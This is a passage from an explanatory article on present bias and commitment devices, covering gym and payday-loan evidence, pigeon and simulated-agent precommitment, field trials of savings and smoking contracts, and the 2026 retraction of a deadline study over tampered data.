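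Overpaying does not by itself show naivety, because a sophisticate who expects to be lazy might deliberately choose a flat fee to make each extra visit free. But a sophisticate should also cancel quickly after giving up on the gym. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that members with standard preferences and few expected visits would delay for ten days at most. The longer delay matches the behavior of the naif with the report, who would also put off a small chore for months.

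They also asked 48 people in a shopping mall how often they expected to go to their health club the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, whereas members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. The comparison is rough because these were different people, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that large. When the researchers asked the same 48 people to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass to a monthly contract.

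Naivety about present bias can explain all of this, but so can people's belief that they will be more efficient in future and have more time for exercise. Forgetting could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain both the cancellations and the choice of contract, but neither explains the optimistic forecasts.

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) reports a laboratory study in which 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83. The study also compared participants' predictions of their immediate choices with the choices they later made. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, participants understood only an estimated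 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. If this is the share of the gap between β and 1 that they expected, β̂ was about 0.97 to 0.985, close to complete naivety.

### Payday borrowers

Experienced borrowers seem to predict their own borrowing much better than less experienced ones. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday, and people often repay one by taking out another. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana and then checked a state-wide loan database. On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 per cent. Of those who were offered no reward, 74 per cent did. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points.

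A borrower may expect to take another loan because the rent will be due, not because they expect to act against their current preferences. To distinguish these cases, Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they valued a promise of $100 if they stayed free of payday debt for eight weeks. The promise is equivalent to a $100 gift combined with a $100 charge for borrowing again. If a consistent, risk-neutral borrower expects the charge to lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent, it costs them about $60 on average, so the promise is worth about $40. People who think they will borrow more than they now want to should value the promise more highly, because the charge will help to restrain them.

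Borrowers valued the promise 30 per cent more than consistent, risk-neutral people would have, even though they were averse to risk, which should have made them value it less. The researchers estimate that β averaged between 0.74 and 0.83 and β̂ between 0.76 and 0.87, so the typical borrower was nearly sophisticated. The 103 academics and other specialists whose forecasts the team had collected expected borrowers, on average, to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4.

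However, *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, a summary of the study by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that borrowers overestimated the effect of an incentive. They predicted that the promise of $100 would reduce their chance of borrowing to 50 per cent, but 70 per cent of those who received the incentive borrowed. J-PAL suggests that experience helps people predict what they will do in familiar conditions but not in new ones. That would also explain why these borrowers differed from the participants who transcribed text, since few people have much practice at predicting how many transcription tasks they will do for a given wage. It also means that people can know that they give in to temptation and still overestimate how much a new remedy will help.

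In Allcott and colleagues' model, the cost of repaying a loan varies randomly from one period to the next, so behaviour changes gradually as naivety increases, without the sudden jump between a β̂ of 0.6 and one of 0.7 in the report example. Borrowers suffer large losses only if they are very naive and remain so.

### Binding oneself when the risk is high

If people foresee their reversals, they should be most eager to bind themselves when a reversal is most likely. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2021), in *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making*, gave 37 people choices about whether to bind themselves. A participant could, for example, commit to receiving 10 Swiss francs in 68 days or leave the decision open. After 28 days, the researchers contacted those who had left it open, who then chose between 7 francs that day and 10 francs 40 days later.

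The researchers estimated each person's k from other choices and used it to calculate the risk of a preference reversal, measured as how much the 7 francs would rise in value relative to the 10 over the 28 days. They also measured insight by checking whether people were more confident in choices where the estimated values were further apart. The more insight participants had, the more their willingness to bind themselves increased with the risk (correlation 0.61). For the group as a whole, the effect of risk was not statistically significant. Weak electrical stimulation at the front of the brain, at a frequency meant to improve insight, made people's choices more sensitive to the risk than sham stimulation did. However, the confidence interval for this difference only just excluded zero.

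In *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, Soutschek, Bulley and Wittekind (2022) used the same task with 37 smokers and 38 non-smokers. Non-smokers bound themselves more often as the calculated risk rose, while smokers' choices showed no clear relation to it. Smokers bound themselves in 37 per cent of choices and non-smokers in 32 per cent, so aversion to commitment doesn't explain the difference. Judging by their own choices, smokers also overestimated how much they valued delayed money by more than non-smokers did.

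These results suggest that some people match commitment to their own weaknesses. But the "risk" in both experiments was calculated from a hyperbolic curve, not from observed reversals, and Glautier and colleagues found that such curves predict an individual's reversals poorly. If the calculated risks were wrong, a smoker who ignored them may not have been making a mistake.

### Misremembered patience

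Why people don't learn to anticipate their present-focused behaviour is an open question on Ericson and Laibson's list. Models of naivety need some answer to it. O'Donoghue and Rabin say it is central to their analysis that people either never fully learn how strong their bias is, or keep underestimating it in particular cases even after admitting it in general.

Faulty memory is one possible reason people are naive about their present bias. In an experiment described in a BlueSky Education press release, Barna Bakó, Antal Ertl and Hubert János Kiss had people choose between the equivalent of €25 in two weeks and the same or a larger sum in four weeks. On a second visit, participants could choose an immediate payment. On a third, they had to recall their earlier answers. Those with present bias remembered less accurately, and thought they had demanded a smaller increase for waiting than they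 really had. For example, someone who had demanded €30 might remember accepting €27.

People who misremember in this direction will think they were more patient than they were, and may expect to be patient next time. But the participants may have forgotten their answers and guessed from a flattering picture of themselves, in which case naivety would have caused the bad memory, not resulted from it. The release does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much naivety misremembering could explain. Bakó suggests keeping a log of one's decisions. Payday borrowers already have something like one, since every new loan comes with a fee and a due date, and this may be part of why experienced borrowers predict their own behavior so well.

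## Why someone would pay to have fewer options

Someone with consistent preferences has no reason to pay for fewer options, because they can ignore the ones they don't want. A sophisticate does, because they know their preference will change. With a k of 0.2 per day, they value the 60 at 20 and the 100 at 25 on day 0, but they know they will take the 60 on day 10. They would therefore pay up to 5 on day 0 for an arrangement that leaves only the 100. On day 10 they value the 60 at 60 and the 100 at 50, so they would then pay up to 10 to get out of the arrangement.

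The date of the fee matters because the person discounts fees as well as rewards. On day 0, they would pay at most 5 immediately, but would agree to pay up to 15 on day 10 or give up as much as 20 of the 100 on day 15.

### What counts as precommitment

A person precommits by removing or penalising a future option so that they will carry out their present plan. Strotz described this strategy in his 1955 article, which opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* where Ulysses tells his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without following them. If he begs for release, they are to tie him tighter. Strotz contrasted precommitment with consistent planning, in which a person who can't bind themselves chooses the best plan that they will actually follow. The sophisticate who spends the cinema coupon on the mediocre film is planning consistently.

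The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his reading, Ulysses is not fully rational, because a fully rational person would not need the ropes, but he is rational enough to know his weakness and work around it. (The story needn't involve discounting, since the song itself may change what Ulysses wants, however near or far the Sirens are.) Elster also required that binding oneself start a causal process in the outside world, which helps distinguish precommitment from several things that resemble it.

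A promise leaves the 60 available and relies on the person's reluctance to break their word. If breaking it would anger a friend, the promise carries a penalty and works as precommitment. A promise to oneself carries no outside penalty, but *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) still counts it as precommitment if the person is unwilling to break it. That condition assumes the very thing in doubt, which is whether the person will still be unwilling to break the promise on day 10.

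Reminders help people who forget their plans, but the person who takes the 60 on day 10 remembers the plan and no longer wants to follow it. A default determines what happens if they do nothing, so making the 100 the default wouldn't stop them from asking for the 60 unless asking were troublesome enough to count as a penalty.

Threats work by influencing other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how negotiators can gain by visibly giving up their freedom to retreat. A union leader who publicly stakes his reputation on a pay rise may get it, but only if the employer hears about the pledge. Locking away the 60, by contrast, would work just as well if nobody else knew. Schelling later wrote about people who use such tactics on themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

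Hard commitment removes a tempting option, while soft commitment adds a penalty for choosing it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention gambling machines that shut down when a player reaches a limit set in advance, and the website stickK, which charges users' credit cards if a third party reports that they missed their goal. The difference is one of degree, since a gambler may find another machine and someone who flushes their cigarettes down the toilet can buy more.

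A soft commitment works only if the penalty is large enough. In the example, a penalty due on day 10 must exceed 10 to stop the person from taking the 60. If the penalty isn't due until day 15, it must exceed 20, because on day 10 the person counts it at only half its value. A penalty of 5 on day 10 is worse than none, because the person takes the 60 anyway and ends up with 55.

### Pigeons that bind themselves

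An animal can bind itself without the warning and plan that Ulysses had. Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds' access to grain immediately and 4 seconds' access after a 4-second wait. The birds invariably took the smaller amount. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice. After a delay of T seconds, one alternative led to the same two options and the other led to the larger reward alone. When T was short, the pigeons kept both options and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they chose the alternative that left only the larger one.

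Mazur's equation predicts this switch. A bird that keeps both options gets 2 seconds of grain after T seconds, and a bird that gives one up gets 4 seconds of grain after T + 4 seconds. With a k of 1 per second, giving up an option becomes more attractive once T exceeds 3 seconds.

In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) tested whether pigeons would do something because it limited their later options. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food immediately, and leaving it alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then offered a key of a different colour earlier in the trial. Pecking this key blocked the small, immediate reward, and three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. They didn't peck it when doing so no longer blocked that reward, so an attraction to the colour can't explain their behaviour.

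These experiments imply that the birds' preferences reversed as the food came closer. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) tested for the reversal directly in six pigeons. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier food didn't make the next trial start sooner.

A pigeon presumably doesn't foresee its own weakness the way Ulysses did, but it can still act like a sophisticate because it has learned from many repetitions what follows each key. Kurth-Nelson and Redish accept that precommitment could arise from reinforcement alone, but say that nobody knows how far it depends on insight in people. Seven of Ainslie's ten birds did not learn to bind themselves even with plenty of practice, so steep discounting doesn't automatically produce commitment.

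Pigeons will also choose soft commitment. In *Commitment using punishment*, pigeons chose between two alternatives. Both led to a later choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, but in one of them a blackout followed the smaller reward as punishment. The longer the delay before the final choice, the more the birds preferred the alternative with punishment. After choosing it, they occasionally took the smaller reward despite the punishment.

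### Which learners will precommit

Programming a learner to do what these pigeons did is harder than one might expect. In temporal-difference reinforcement learning, a simulated agent learns a value for each situation from the reward it receives there and the discounted value of the next situation. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010), Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave a version of Rachlin and Green's task to four such agents, each with a different method of discounting hyperbolically, and three of them never precommitted.

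For example, suppose an agent facing the 60 and the 100 learns that on day 10 the open choice is worth 60, because the agent will take the 60, and the restricted choice is worth 50. If it stores only these two numbers, it has to discount both over the same ten days to value them on day 0. Any ordinary discounting rule will leave the larger number larger, so the agent prefers the open choice on both days.

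The agent that did precommit consists of many sub-agents, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish call μAgents. Each discounts exponentially at its own rate, and the whole agent acts on the average of their values. Suppose there are only two sub-agents, one that values only immediate rewards and one that doesn't discount at all. On day 0 the first values both rewards at 0 and the second values them at 60 and 100, so the averages are 30 and 50. On day 10 both value the 60 at 60, but the first still values the 100 at 0 and the second values it at 100, so the averages are 60 and 50. These averages equal the values of the beta-delta chooser with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. The whole agent switches from the 100 to the 60, although neither sub-agent does.

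In Sozou's model, a person who doesn't know the hazard rate also averages exponential curves, but surviving to day 10 is evidence of a lower hazard rate, so they then give less weight to the steep curves. The μAgents keep the same weights, so the preference reversal remains.

In the main simulation, 1,000 sub-agents chose between a reward of 10 after one time step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps, with an overall k of 1. The agent chose the smaller reward 5.2 times as often as the larger. But when it could restrict itself 100 steps before this choice, it did so 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open.

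Timing matters because the agent has to commit before its preference switches. By Mazur's equation, the switch comes 10.25 steps before the choice with these rewards, so an offer of commitment five steps ahead is too late. A higher k moves the switch earlier. For the 60 and the 100, raising k from 0.2 to 1 moves it from 2.5 to 6.5 days before the 60 arrives. If the offer comes early enough, however, the more impulsive agent is more eager to commit, because a patient agent would often wait anyway and has less to gain. Kurth-Nelson and Redish conclude that anyone offering commitment to people with addictions should do it as far ahead as possible.

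In *Restricting Temptations*, Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013) report that impulsive people benefit more from commitment. In two studies, men chose between seeing a mildly attractive erotic image immediately and a more attractive one after a delay. In one task, they could remove the immediate option. In another, they could only say they would wait, and the immediate image stayed available. The men waited more often when they could remove the immediate option. When it stayed available, they quite often said they would wait and then gave up, especially when the delay was long.

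People who gave in most often in a separate willpower task gained most from binding themselves, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two studies. Part of the correlation comes from how Crockett and colleagues calculated the gain. They compared the binding task with the average of the other tasks, including the willpower task, so anyone who did badly on the willpower task, even by chance, would seem to benefit more from binding.

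Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that small differences in the discount curve can determine whether an agent precommits. In one simulation, an agent with 1,000 sub-agents precommitted and an agent with 100 did not, although their average curves looked almost the same. Raising the discount factor of the slowest-discounting of the 100 sub-agents from 0.99 to 0.999 was enough to make the second agent precommit. This sub-agent has little effect on the average curve at short delays, but it accounts for most of the remaining value at long ones.

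Two people with the same estimated k might therefore differ in whether they want to commit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish illustrate this with discount curves measured in two people, though they only calculated what these people should prefer and did not offer them a commitment. If they are right, k is a poor basis for judging who ought to bind themselves, and Soutschek and colleagues used it that way when they compared smokers with non-smokers.

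### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

A person may also pay to remove the 60 even though they expect to turn it down. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give the example of a woman who decides in the morning that she wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at midday. She may be able to resist it, but resisting is unpleasant, so she goes to a vegetarian restaurant.

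In their model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options on the menu. Here u is the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they choose.

Suppose that on day 0 the 100 has a u of 25 and the 60 has a u of 20, as in the hyperbolic example. The 100 isn't tempting, so its v is 0, and the 60 has a v of 3. With both on the menu, the person compares u + v, which is 25 for the 100 and 23 for the 60, and waits for the 100. The menu is worth 25 − 3 = 22 because they have to resist the 60, so they would pay up to 3 to have it removed. If the v of the 60 is 8, its u + v is 28, and they take it. The menu is then worth 28 − 8 = 20, and they would pay up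 to 5 to remove the 60, the same amount as the hyperbolic sophisticate.

Someone who pays for a smaller menu may therefore be avoiding either a preference reversal or effort. Telling which requires leaving the 60 on the menu and seeing whether they take it. Crockett and colleagues' non-binding task did something like this, and some of the men gave up. But the results of *Conquering the inner couch potato* count against the idea that people commit because they expect their willpower to fail. A simpler rival model fitted people's choices between immediate and delayed rewards as closely as the willpower model did, so it scored much better in a comparison that penalises complexity. The willpower account also predicted that estimates of willpower from people's choices would differ from estimates based on the rewards they obtained, but the two were much the same.

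In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has the same preferences in the morning and at midday, so there is no dynamic inconsistency. These preferences cover the menu as well as the meal. Gul and Pesendorfer consider this an advantage when judging whether commitment makes someone better off. In Strotz's account, removing the 60 pleases the person on day 0 and frustrates them on day 10, so it is unclear which day's preference should count. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, however, removing a temptation the person didn't want beforehand is an unambiguous improvement.

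That clarity comes at least partly from how Gul and Pesendorfer describe the person. They acknowledge that someone who can't resist temptation at all behaves exactly as Strotz's model predicts. We can't tell from such a person's choices whether they have one set of preferences or two, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether commitment is good for them.

The model also assumes set betweenness, which means that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu must be no better than A and no worse than B. In *Temptation Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter values salad at 10 and either cake or crisps at 4, and is equally likely to crave cake or crisps. If they can't resist the one they crave, a menu of salad and cake is worth 7 on average, and so is a menu of salad and crisps.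 A menu with all three is worth only 4, because whichever they crave will be on it. Gul and Pesendorfer recognise that temptation may be random like this, but exclude it to keep their model close to the standard one.

### The cost of losing an option

An option that is tempting on most days may be badly needed on others. People who are unsure what they will want later may prefer a larger menu, even if they expect to use only one thing on it. The economist David Kreps studied this preference, the opposite of wanting fewer options, in 1979.

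Suppose that with probability p there will be an emergency on day 10 that makes the early reward worth 150 instead of 60. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.2 takes the early reward in either case, since both 60 and 150 are more than the 50 at which they then value the 100. On day 0, when rewards on day 10 have a weight of one third, keeping the choice open is worth

(1/3) × [60(1 − p) + 150p] = 20 + 30p

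Hard commitment to the 100 is worth 25 whatever happens, so it is the better choice only if p is below 1/6. When p is higher, the person is just as prone to reversal. They still expect to take the 60 on an ordinary day and wish they wouldn't, but committing would mean a greater expected loss from giving up the 150 in an emergency.

Soft commitment can do better than either. The person owes a penalty of 15 on day 10 if they take the early reward. On an ordinary day, taking it would leave them with 45, so they wait for the 100. In an emergency, they pay the penalty and keep 135, which is worth 45 on day 0. The arrangement is therefore worth 25 + 20p.

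| Chance of an emergency | No commitment | Hard commitment | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 30% | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| 60% | 38 | 25 | 37 |

The penalty works well here because an emergency is so different from an ordinary day. Suppose instead that the early reward could be worth any amount. On day 0 the person wants to take it only if it will be worth more than 75, but without a penalty they will take it whenever it is worth more than 50. A penalty of 25 would raise that threshold to 75. But the person would then pay 25 every time they had a good reason to take it, so a smaller penalty may be better overall, even though it lets through a few bad decisions.

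If outsiders could verify emergencies, a contract could make an exception for them. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study the harder case in which only the person knows how much they need the money, and they will later be tempted to overstate it. They ask which spending choices someone with present bias should leave open. The best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving, and under certain conditions on how needs vary, that minimum is the only restriction required.

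Some rule of this kind is worth having because a tempted person may want to spend more than even their greatest possible need would have justified when they made the plan. Ruling out those amounts does no harm by the standard of the original plan. When the minimum is the only restriction, the person can spend freely up to the limit it sets, and will often spend somewhat more than they had planned. People with the greatest needs can't exceed the limit, however good their reasons, because someone who was merely tempted would ask for the same amount.

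## Do commitment devices work?

Someone who foresees that they will take the 60 has a reason to bind themselves, but a commitment device may still do them no good. They may not want it at the price, or they may accept it and behave as before. They may also keep to their plan and end up worse off, because the device stopped them from adapting when their circumstances changed. Researchers therefore have to find out separately whether people take a device, whether it changes what they do, and whether it makes them better off.

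People who volunteer for a commitment device may be more determined than those who refuse it, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the device's effect. In the better trials, researchers offer the device to people picked at random and compare everyone who was offered it, including those who turned it down, with people who weren't offered it.

### Locked savings, forfeited deposits and penalty wages

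*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a test of a restricted savings account at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients who opened the account chose a date or an amount, and they couldn't withdraw any money until they reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so it offered no financial reward for accepting the restriction. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one.

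After twelve months, average balances had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. The difference was only about $8, but Ashraf and colleagues put it at 81% of the clients' earlier savings. About a quarter of the group (202 of 842) opened an account, so if the offer had no effect on the others, opening one raised a client's balance by about 1,700 pesos on average. Some of this could be due to the bank's visit, since the control group received none. People may also have moved money into the bank from elsewhere without saving more overall.

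Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money fit hyperbolic discounting were more likely to open an account. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant. The result for women suggests that some clients wanted protection from their own impatience, but Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out that a locked account can also keep money away from a spouse, or from relatives who expect help. Most clients also made only a weak commitment. Of the 202, 140 locked their accounts until a chosen date, which gave them no reason to keep making deposits, and only two arranged automatic transfers.

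A device aimed at a single temptation is easier to interpret. Giné and colleagues worked with the same bank, whose marketers approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, at random, a contract to stop smoking. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed it. By the end, they had deposited an average of 550 pesos ($11), roughly what six months of cigarettes would have cost them.

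At six months, smokers who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. People could pass by abstaining for a few days, so Giné and colleagues put more weight on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed that test, and the rate among smokers who had received the offer was an estimated 3.4 to 5.7 points higher.

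The top of that range is hard to believe. If the offer affected only the 11 per cent who signed, it must have raised their success rate by about 31 points to produce a difference of 3.4 points, and by about 52 to produce a difference of 5.7. But only 34 per cent of those who signed had passed at six months. Unless many of the others quit later, or the offer influenced smokers who refused it, the true effect is probably near the bottom of the range or below it. That would still be a good result, because smoking is hard to quit.

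It isn't certain that the money at risk caused it. Most of those who signed also had a bank employee visiting them every week to collect deposits, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial, notes that nobody knows how much these visits contributed. (Karlan was president of stickK, the website that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as they disclose.)

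Commitment can also work through wages. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers in India choose a daily target. Workers earned the usual piece rate if they reached it and only half that rate if they fell short, so a time-consistent worker had no reason to set one. Workers chose a target about a third of the time, and having the option raised output by around 2 per cent. If the option had no effect on days when workers declined it, it raised output by about 6 per cent on days when they used it.

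In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for three weeks. Paying drivers to arrive sober reduced their daytime drinking. More than half were willing to give up some money to make their payments depend on sobriety, although they could have taken unconditional payments and stayed sober anyway.

### The deadline study and its retraction

Until 2026, the best-known evidence on commitment devices came from *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by the behavioural scientists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. They reported that people will impose costly deadlines on themselves and that these deadlines improve performance, but that evenly spaced deadlines imposed by someone else improve it more.

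They supported this with two main studies. In Study 1, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other set their own. In Study 2, 60 students proofread three documents over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected an average of 136.1 errors, compared with 71.1 among those who could hand in everything on the last day. Students who set their own deadlines fell in between.

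The economists Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, published in July 2026 in *Psychological Science*, the same journal as the original. Hyndman and Bisin (2026) found that the type of deadline had what their abstract calls a "negligible effect" on performance. Their 2025 preprint gives the details. They randomly assigned 124 people to imposed, self-set or final deadlines, and doubled the original payments and penalties. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or earnings. About nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so.

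Many participants never handed in their work. Even with imposed deadlines, which produced the highest submission rate, participants submitted only 52 per cent of the documents, whereas everyone in the original study had apparently submitted all three. The low rate doesn't seem to be the result of a careless experiment, because people who reported spending longer on a document found more errors in it, and those who did well on one document did well on the others. Hyndman and Bisin had also run a nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024 and got almost the same results.

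The replication rules out anything like the original effect, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the true effect may not be "negligible". Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original results, which were enormous. With about 41 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.6 standard deviations.

A failed replication doesn't by itself suggest misconduct. The evidence of tampering came from spreadsheets that Hyndman received from Ariely's MIT email account in 2006 and passed on in 2023 to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they examined the file for the proofreading study. They could reproduce all the averages and standard errors in the published figure from it, but the data looked nothing like real answers.

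In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who found the same number of errors in each of the three documents, and the twins' identification numbers were ten apart. Scores on the three documents were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication. Participants also estimated how many minutes they spent on each document. In the replication, 85 per cent of people gave round numbers, as one would expect. In the original data, only 11.7 per cent of the estimates were round, about as many as chance would produce.

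Study 1 had a different problem, which Simonsohn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*. In the section with imposed deadlines, each student's final grade was the average of five marks, including full marks for participation. The same rule reproduced the recorded grades of 36 of the 49 students who had set their own deadlines. The other 13 grades were off by whole numbers such as 4, 10 or 20, and 12 of the 13 differences favoured the claim that students do better when they spread out their deadlines. In the published paper, students who had spread out their own deadlines did about as well as those with imposed deadlines. After Simonsohn and colleagues recalculated the grades, the first group averaged 84.9, well below the second group's 88.8.

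They could also date the changes. A 2001 working paper reported a test statistic that matches the recalculated grades, while the one in the published article matches the altered grades. The working paper doesn't include the analysis of students who spread out their deadlines. Wertenbroch's copies of the reviews confirm that a journal reviewer had asked for it. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that the data from both studies had been tampered with, but did not name a person responsible.

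Correcting the 13 grades doesn't change the average for either section, so students with imposed deadlines still have the higher average in Study 1. This only weakly supports deadlines, even if the remaining data are genuine. Two sections of a course may differ in many ways, and the final grade included an exam and a project as well as the three papers. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, had already looked at the raw data and found no significant difference in the marks for the papers.

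Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and accepted that "much or all of the data" were false. He said he had never had access to the data and asked the journal to retract the article. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" but wrote that he could not answer the questions they raised from his records or memory. He said he would cooperate with the journal. In 2024 he had refused Hyndman and Bisin permission to publish their own analysis of the files, arguing among other things that these might not be the actual data. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), he said in a video on 31 August that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. The retraction notice is dated 2 September 2026.

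The retraction removes the main evidence that imposed deadlines work better than self-set ones and that self-set ones work better than none. It has much less bearing on whether people want deadlines. Wertenbroch stresses this distinction in his statement, and the replication supports him, since most participants set deadlines without any measurable benefit. However, they risked fairly little money by doing so, because late penalties could take at most their earnings and $5 of their participation fee.

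### Deadlines that lower completion

Other researchers had doubted the benefits of deadlines long before the retraction. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) offered 74 students $95 for studying 75 hours in a campus library over five weeks. Some could spread the hours however they liked. The others also had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second and so on, or lose the whole payment. Of the 38 students with weekly targets, 15 earned the money, compared with 22 of the 36 without them. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

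Burger and colleagues then checked how many of the 22 would still have been paid under the weekly targets. Only 14 would, or 39 per cent of their group, almost exactly the success rate of the students who had targets. So the targets don't seem to have made anyone work more steadily. They mostly disqualified people who would have caught up later, and may have put others off altogether, since nine students with targets never logged an hour, compared with two without them.

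In a 2019 study, Bisin and Hyndman also tested self-set deadlines. Students could earn $15 for each of three long lists of words that they put into alphabetical order within two weeks. A student who missed a deadline could no longer be paid for that list. Depending on the session, 33 to 62 per cent of those who had the choice set an early deadline for the first list. Students who could set deadlines completed 36.8 per cent of their lists, compared with 40.6 per cent for those with imposed deadlines and 47.0 per cent for those with only the final deadline.

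The difference between self-set deadlines and none is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) if all 384 lists in these two groups count as separate observations. But the lists belonged to only 128 students, and a student who gave up on one list usually gave up on the rest, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies. In a shorter version with a single list, students who could set a deadline completed slightly more than those who couldn't, but the difference wasn't significant. The safest conclusion is that the deadlines didn't help.

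Bisin and Hyndman give a plausible explanation of how deadlines could do harm. Many students started shortly before a deadline and made a mistake. The software reported that the list contained an error but not where, so they ran out of time. Without an early deadline, they could have tried again. This is the same loss of flexibility that makes hard commitment unattractive to someone who may have an emergency, except that these students seem not to have foreseen it.

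Deadlines can also affect people who merely forget. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people to complete an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. Responses were lowest with a month and highest with no deadline. The researchers suggest that people given a month may have felt free to wait, and that some then forgot.

### Paying for a device and then failing

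Two thirds of the smokers who signed the contract in the Philippines lost their deposits. Some may have smoked less, and those who failed had deposited less money than those who succeeded, but a commitment device could easily do more harm than good if most of its users fail.

Partial naivety can produce this result. Suppose three people have a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. On day 0, each can choose a penalty that they will owe on day 10 if they take the 60 instead of waiting for the 100. Each picks the smallest whole number that they think will make them wait.

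| Believed β (β̂) | Penalty chosen | What they do on day 10 | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | Wait | 100 |
| 0.55 | 6 | Take the 60 and pay | 54 |
| 0.8 | None | Take the 60 | 60 |

The person with a β̂ of 0.55 is almost right about themselves but does worst. They expect the 100 to be worth 55 to them on day 10, so a penalty of 6 seems enough. When day 10 comes, it is worth only 50 to them, so they take the 54 that remains after the penalty. The person with a β̂ of 0.8 sees no need for a penalty and so avoids paying one.

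Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports a similar result from another savings experiment in the Philippines. Clients agreed to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John attributes this to clients choosing penalties too small to keep them saving. Average savings can therefore rise even when most users lose money on the device.

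In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2021) offered people with high blood pressure in rural India several kinds of contract committing them to visit a doctor. Many people paid for one, but the contracts had no effect on visits or health. A substantial number of buyers never went, so they lost their money. The researchers estimate that many of these patients were partially naive, meaning they knew they needed some commitment but overestimated how much a weak one would help.

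Burger and colleagues mention a study of people in England who bet on their own weight loss, the vast majority of whom lost their bets. Such results don't prove that everyone who failed was wrong to sign up, because a gamble can be worthwhile even if it has a low chance of success. A smoker who risks $11 on a one-in-three chance of quitting may be making an excellent bet. The doctor's-visit contracts are much harder to defend, because people offered them didn't go to the doctor any more often than people who weren't.

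### What take-up reveals

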